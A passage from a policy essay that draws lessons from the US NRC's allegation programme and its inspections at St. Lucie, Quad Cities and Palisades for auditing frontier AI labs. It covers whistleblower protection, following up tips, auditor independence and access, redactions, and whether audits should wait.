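Workers can also take a concern straight to the agency, which calls such a report an allegation. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* counts 261 allegations in 2024, down from 268 the year before. The agency substantiated 18 percent of those about reactors and 39 percent of those about other users of nuclear material, such as fuel factories, although some cases were still open. The five-year averages were about 22 and 47 percent.

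So most reactor allegations did not hold up, or were too vague to check. But the NRC also learns from how many arrive. Workers who trusted their managers would normally go to them first, so a sudden rise may mean that people at a plant are afraid to speak up. The NRC calls such a workplace "chilled". In 2024 the median plant had three allegations from people on site, and a typical two-reactor plant got a closer look if it had more than nine. Two plants passed the threshold that year. They appear here with a third, using the latest counts from the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* (2026):

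| Plant | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Lucie, Florida | 5 | 4 | 21 | 3 | 2 |
| Quad Cities, Illinois | 1 | 3 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Palisades, Michigan | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 12 |

During a routine inspection at St. Lucie that ended in June 2024, inspectors interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection, and concluded that they felt free to raise concerns. But most of the complaints about a chilled workplace were about the operations department, which runs the reactors. In a separate evaluation there, a team led by a specialist spoke to about 75 people and found that senior managers' behaviour had made most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns through their own chain of command. If the NRC had relied on the first 12 interviews, it would have missed the problem.

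Quad Cities had a similar jump in allegations, but inspectors spoke to 179 people there and judged the environment adequate. One of the two alarms in 2024 was therefore false, or at least unconfirmed. Allegations fell sharply at both plants the next year, which could mean that conditions had improved or that workers had given up on the NRC.

The Palisades nuclear plant is an example of audits, insiders and publicity working together. The NRC had received six allegations about the plant by the end of June 2026. In July it began an inspection, prompted by its routine inspections and what it called "other avenues", which may have included the allegations. It received at least six more allegations by the end of September, perhaps because seeing inspectors ask questions made workers more willing to talk.

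The NRC (2026) told Holtec, the plant's owner, in an October letter that two departments were chilled. One was quality assurance, which checks other people's work. The inspectors found no violations and thought that most staff felt free to speak. But the plant's own complaint records had contained warnings, and its managers' responses had not worked. The NRC asked Holtec to send a plan within 30 days and to hire an independent organisation to evaluate the problem. It published the letter and issued a news release about it.

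The NRC also updates its tables of allegations every month, which include how many it has substantiated. Karl Koch of the AI Whistleblower Initiative wants AI labs to publish similar figures about their own hotlines.

The programme does less well at protecting the people who use it. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of the retaliation complaints it received in 2024. Most of those that warranted investigation were still open. An investigation can take a year, which is longer than a dismissed AI engineer on a work visa could wait.

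The inspections are also shrinking. In March 2026 the commission voted for changes that, with others made or proposed, cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The agency says plants' performance has improved since 2000. Morgan Lewis, a law firm with a nuclear practice, notes in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) that the NRC dropped five inspection procedures that had turned up few problems and moved their most important parts into others.

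That is a risky way to judge an inspection, because the road audits in Indonesia would have failed the same test even though they prevented a good deal of theft. An NRC staff member told CNN that inspectors had found "significant safety findings" that the plants had missed. In September, a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked whether the NRC had properly assessed the combined effect of its reforms on independent oversight. If the cuts go too far, oversight will have to rely more on workers' allegations, with fewer inspectors to follow them up.

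Anthropic has given a METR team access similar to an employee's, making the team the nearest thing to a resident inspector at an AI lab. But METR is there by invitation and cannot order Anthropic to do anything.

### Someone safe to tell

Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI labs to interview staff as well as read documents. But managers may work out who said what, especially when only a dozen people knew the information. Auditors could interview all twelve for the same length of time and with the same questions, so that an interview doesn't mark anyone as the source. Judging from St. Lucie, choosing the right department matters even more. If the lab picks the interviewees, the auditors may meet only people with nothing to report.

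Interviews would be more useful if the law protected what employees told the auditor. California's SB 53 does not clearly do this, but lawmakers could add accredited auditors to the people employees may tell under the law. In the earlier hypothetical example, insiders got only 6 percent of violations corrected, partly because half of their reports led to no action. If the same reports went to auditors who could confirm them, and 90 percent then led to action, insiders would get 10.8 percent of violations corrected, even if no more employees spoke up.

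LawAI warns against protecting disclosures too broadly. If the law protected everything an employee said about a frontier model, a rival could hire an engineer to obtain the model's weights or secret training methods. Publishing details of a dangerous ability could also help others reproduce it. LawAI proposes a confidential government channel, perhaps the only one that the law would protect. Auditors bound to secrecy could work in much the same way. They would also need stolen files less than a journalist does, because an employee could tell them which record to ask for.

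The worry that people will stop speaking frankly to each other is harder to answer. Engineers who expect an auditor to read their messages may keep their doubts out of writing, and Meta's lawyers reportedly began screening sensitive research after Frances Haugen's leak. Auditors can require certain records, such as test results and the reasons for each release, and treat a missing one as a failure, but they cannot make anyone write a candid message to a colleague. Every design here would probably reduce candour somewhat, and confidential interviews are useful partly because they can recover things that nobody wrote down.

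### Following up tips

Brundage and colleagues propose extra reviews after major events, such as a new release or a serious incident, and Gomez and colleagues list quick ad hoc reviews among the options for internal auditors. A credible tip could also trigger a review. The main risk is false alarms. Between 2006 and 2016, the US Labor Department's safety agency dismissed 66 percent of the whistleblower complaints it received under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and only 20 percent ended well for the whistleblower, according to figures that Kuang and colleagues cite. Their own results suggest that even baseless allegations raise companies' audit fees.

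Tips can be worth following even if most of them are wrong. Suppose that labs skip a promised test in 5 percent of releases, and that auditors have time to check 20 releases. If they choose at random, they will find one skipped test on average. If they follow 20 tips that are as reliable as the NRC's reactor allegations were in 2024, they will find between three and four on average. A first check may also take little work, since it may only involve asking for one document. Auditors should still check some releases at random, because otherwise they would never check a lab whose staff are too frightened to send tips.

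Rewards would bring in more tips, both good and bad. The law behind the SEC's programme allows rewards of 10 to 30 percent of the money recovered. That formula would do little under SB 53. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, so the reward for reporting one could be at most $300,000, half of what the engineer in the earlier equity example could expect to lose by reporting. A reward for AI whistleblowers would therefore have to come with much larger fines, or be a fixed sum that does not depend on them.

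Paying whistleblowers a share of the fine also gives them a reason to wait, because they can't collect anything until the lab has broken the rule. For a biology test, an employee's warning is most useful before the launch. A fixed reward could be larger for a warning that arrives in time to stop a release, although someone would then have to judge whether the lab would otherwise have gone ahead.

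### Paying auditors and letting them in

Some objections to audits remain however many tips auditors receive. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that more technical access makes an audit better but also makes theft more likely, since a spy could bribe or hack each additional person who has access to a model's weights. They suggest giving different auditors different levels of access, limiting how long it lasts and how much they can extract, and letting them see the most sensitive material only in a closed "clean room". Brundage and colleagues would let a few members of an audit team read some material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. An auditor checking whether a lab skipped a test needs only the test results and the release date, not the weights.

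That also helps with the shortage of auditors. Gomez and colleagues compare three kinds of check. Testing a model's dangerous abilities requires scarce specialists, can delay a release and produces the results that go out of date fastest. Checking the systems around the model, such as access controls and monitoring, comes in the middle. Checking how the company makes decisions, including whether it follows its own conditions for releasing a model, costs least and stays valid longest, and experienced auditors from other industries can already do much of this work. The few people who can test a frontier model's knowledge of biology therefore don't need to spend their time checking whether the company followed its procedures.

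Having labs pay their own auditors is a separate problem. In Gujarat, auditors became more honest under a system that stopped factories from choosing and paying them. Brundage and colleagues say people should urgently explore ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want standard contract terms, so that a lab can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between labs and audit firms.

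Assigning auditors by lottery, as Gujarat did, would not achieve much with only three or four qualified organisations, but labs could still pay into a common fund whose managers chose the auditor. METR took no fee for its work at OpenAI and still worried about losing access, so the fund's managers would also need the power to guarantee auditors access.

The public also needs to know what a lab has held back. Brundage and colleagues accept that outsiders will often see only a summary or a redacted report, while the board and sometimes a regulator read the full report. SB 53 makes labs describe the kind of material they have removed from their published documents. The NRC is stricter. In its letter about Palisades, it told Holtec that the company's reply would be public, and that Holtec must identify any specific passages it wanted to withhold and justify each request in detail.

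A lab might object that a precise list of its redactions would tell rivals where its secrets are. The lab could instead give the full list to a regulator and publish a shorter one, stating how much the missing evidence matters to the conclusion. METR did something similar with its table of what it could and could not discuss about Anthropic.

People outside the lab need a different kind of help, because researchers who probe a released model may break its terms of service and lose their account or face a lawsuit. Bommasani and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which are legal protections for people who test models in good faith. A criminal who gets caught might claim to have been doing research, so Brundage and colleagues would protect only people who follow established good practice, and would take care not to excuse anyone from responsibility for real harm. A safe harbour would not have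 helped Hugging Face's staff get past the filters that blocked their investigation, because it stops a company from punishing testers but does not oblige it to answer their questions.

### Should audits wait?

Some people, including Ajeya Cotra, think it is too early to audit AI labs because there is no settled way to check the labs' claims about risk. Gomez and colleagues, who favour internal audits, agree that standards and methods of evaluation are still at an early stage. LawAI calls whistleblower laws "a promising place to start" because they place little burden on companies, are easy to enforce and have support from both parties. LawAI was comparing these laws with AI legislation in general and did not argue against audits. It would be reasonable to combine the two positions by protecting insiders and making labs publish more now, then bringing in auditors once there are settled standards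 and methods for them to use.

Another reason to favour the plan, besides convenience, is that a weak audit standard could be hard to undo. Bommasani and colleagues warn that early policy choices can have this problem. Once labs had certificates and audit firms had clients, both would have reasons to defend the standard. A certificate might also reassure customers and lawmakers who would otherwise keep asking questions. Brundage and colleagues, who also worry about audits becoming a "checkbox exercise", want audit conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model comes out roughly every 110 days, so an annual certificate could be three models out of date before it expired.

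Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot give people well-founded trust in a lab, because many of the important details are confidential for good reasons and take an expert to interpret. This is a reason not to delay audits. Bommasani and colleagues recommend whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and public disclosure together, while accepting that AI evaluation is not yet a rigorous science.

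Unsettled standards are as much a problem for insiders as for auditors, since a law that protects an employee who thinks a model is too dangerous won't make the danger easier to prove. Auditors could already check whether labs ran the tests they promised. It makes sense to start with those checks and to certify models as safe only once researchers know how to support that claim.

Auditing labs against their own promises would give them a reason to promise less. If a lab deleted a biology test from its framework a month before a release, an auditor who checked the release against the current version would have no grounds to object. But anyone who had kept the old version could notice the change, as *Fortune* did when OpenAI weakened its framework in 2025.
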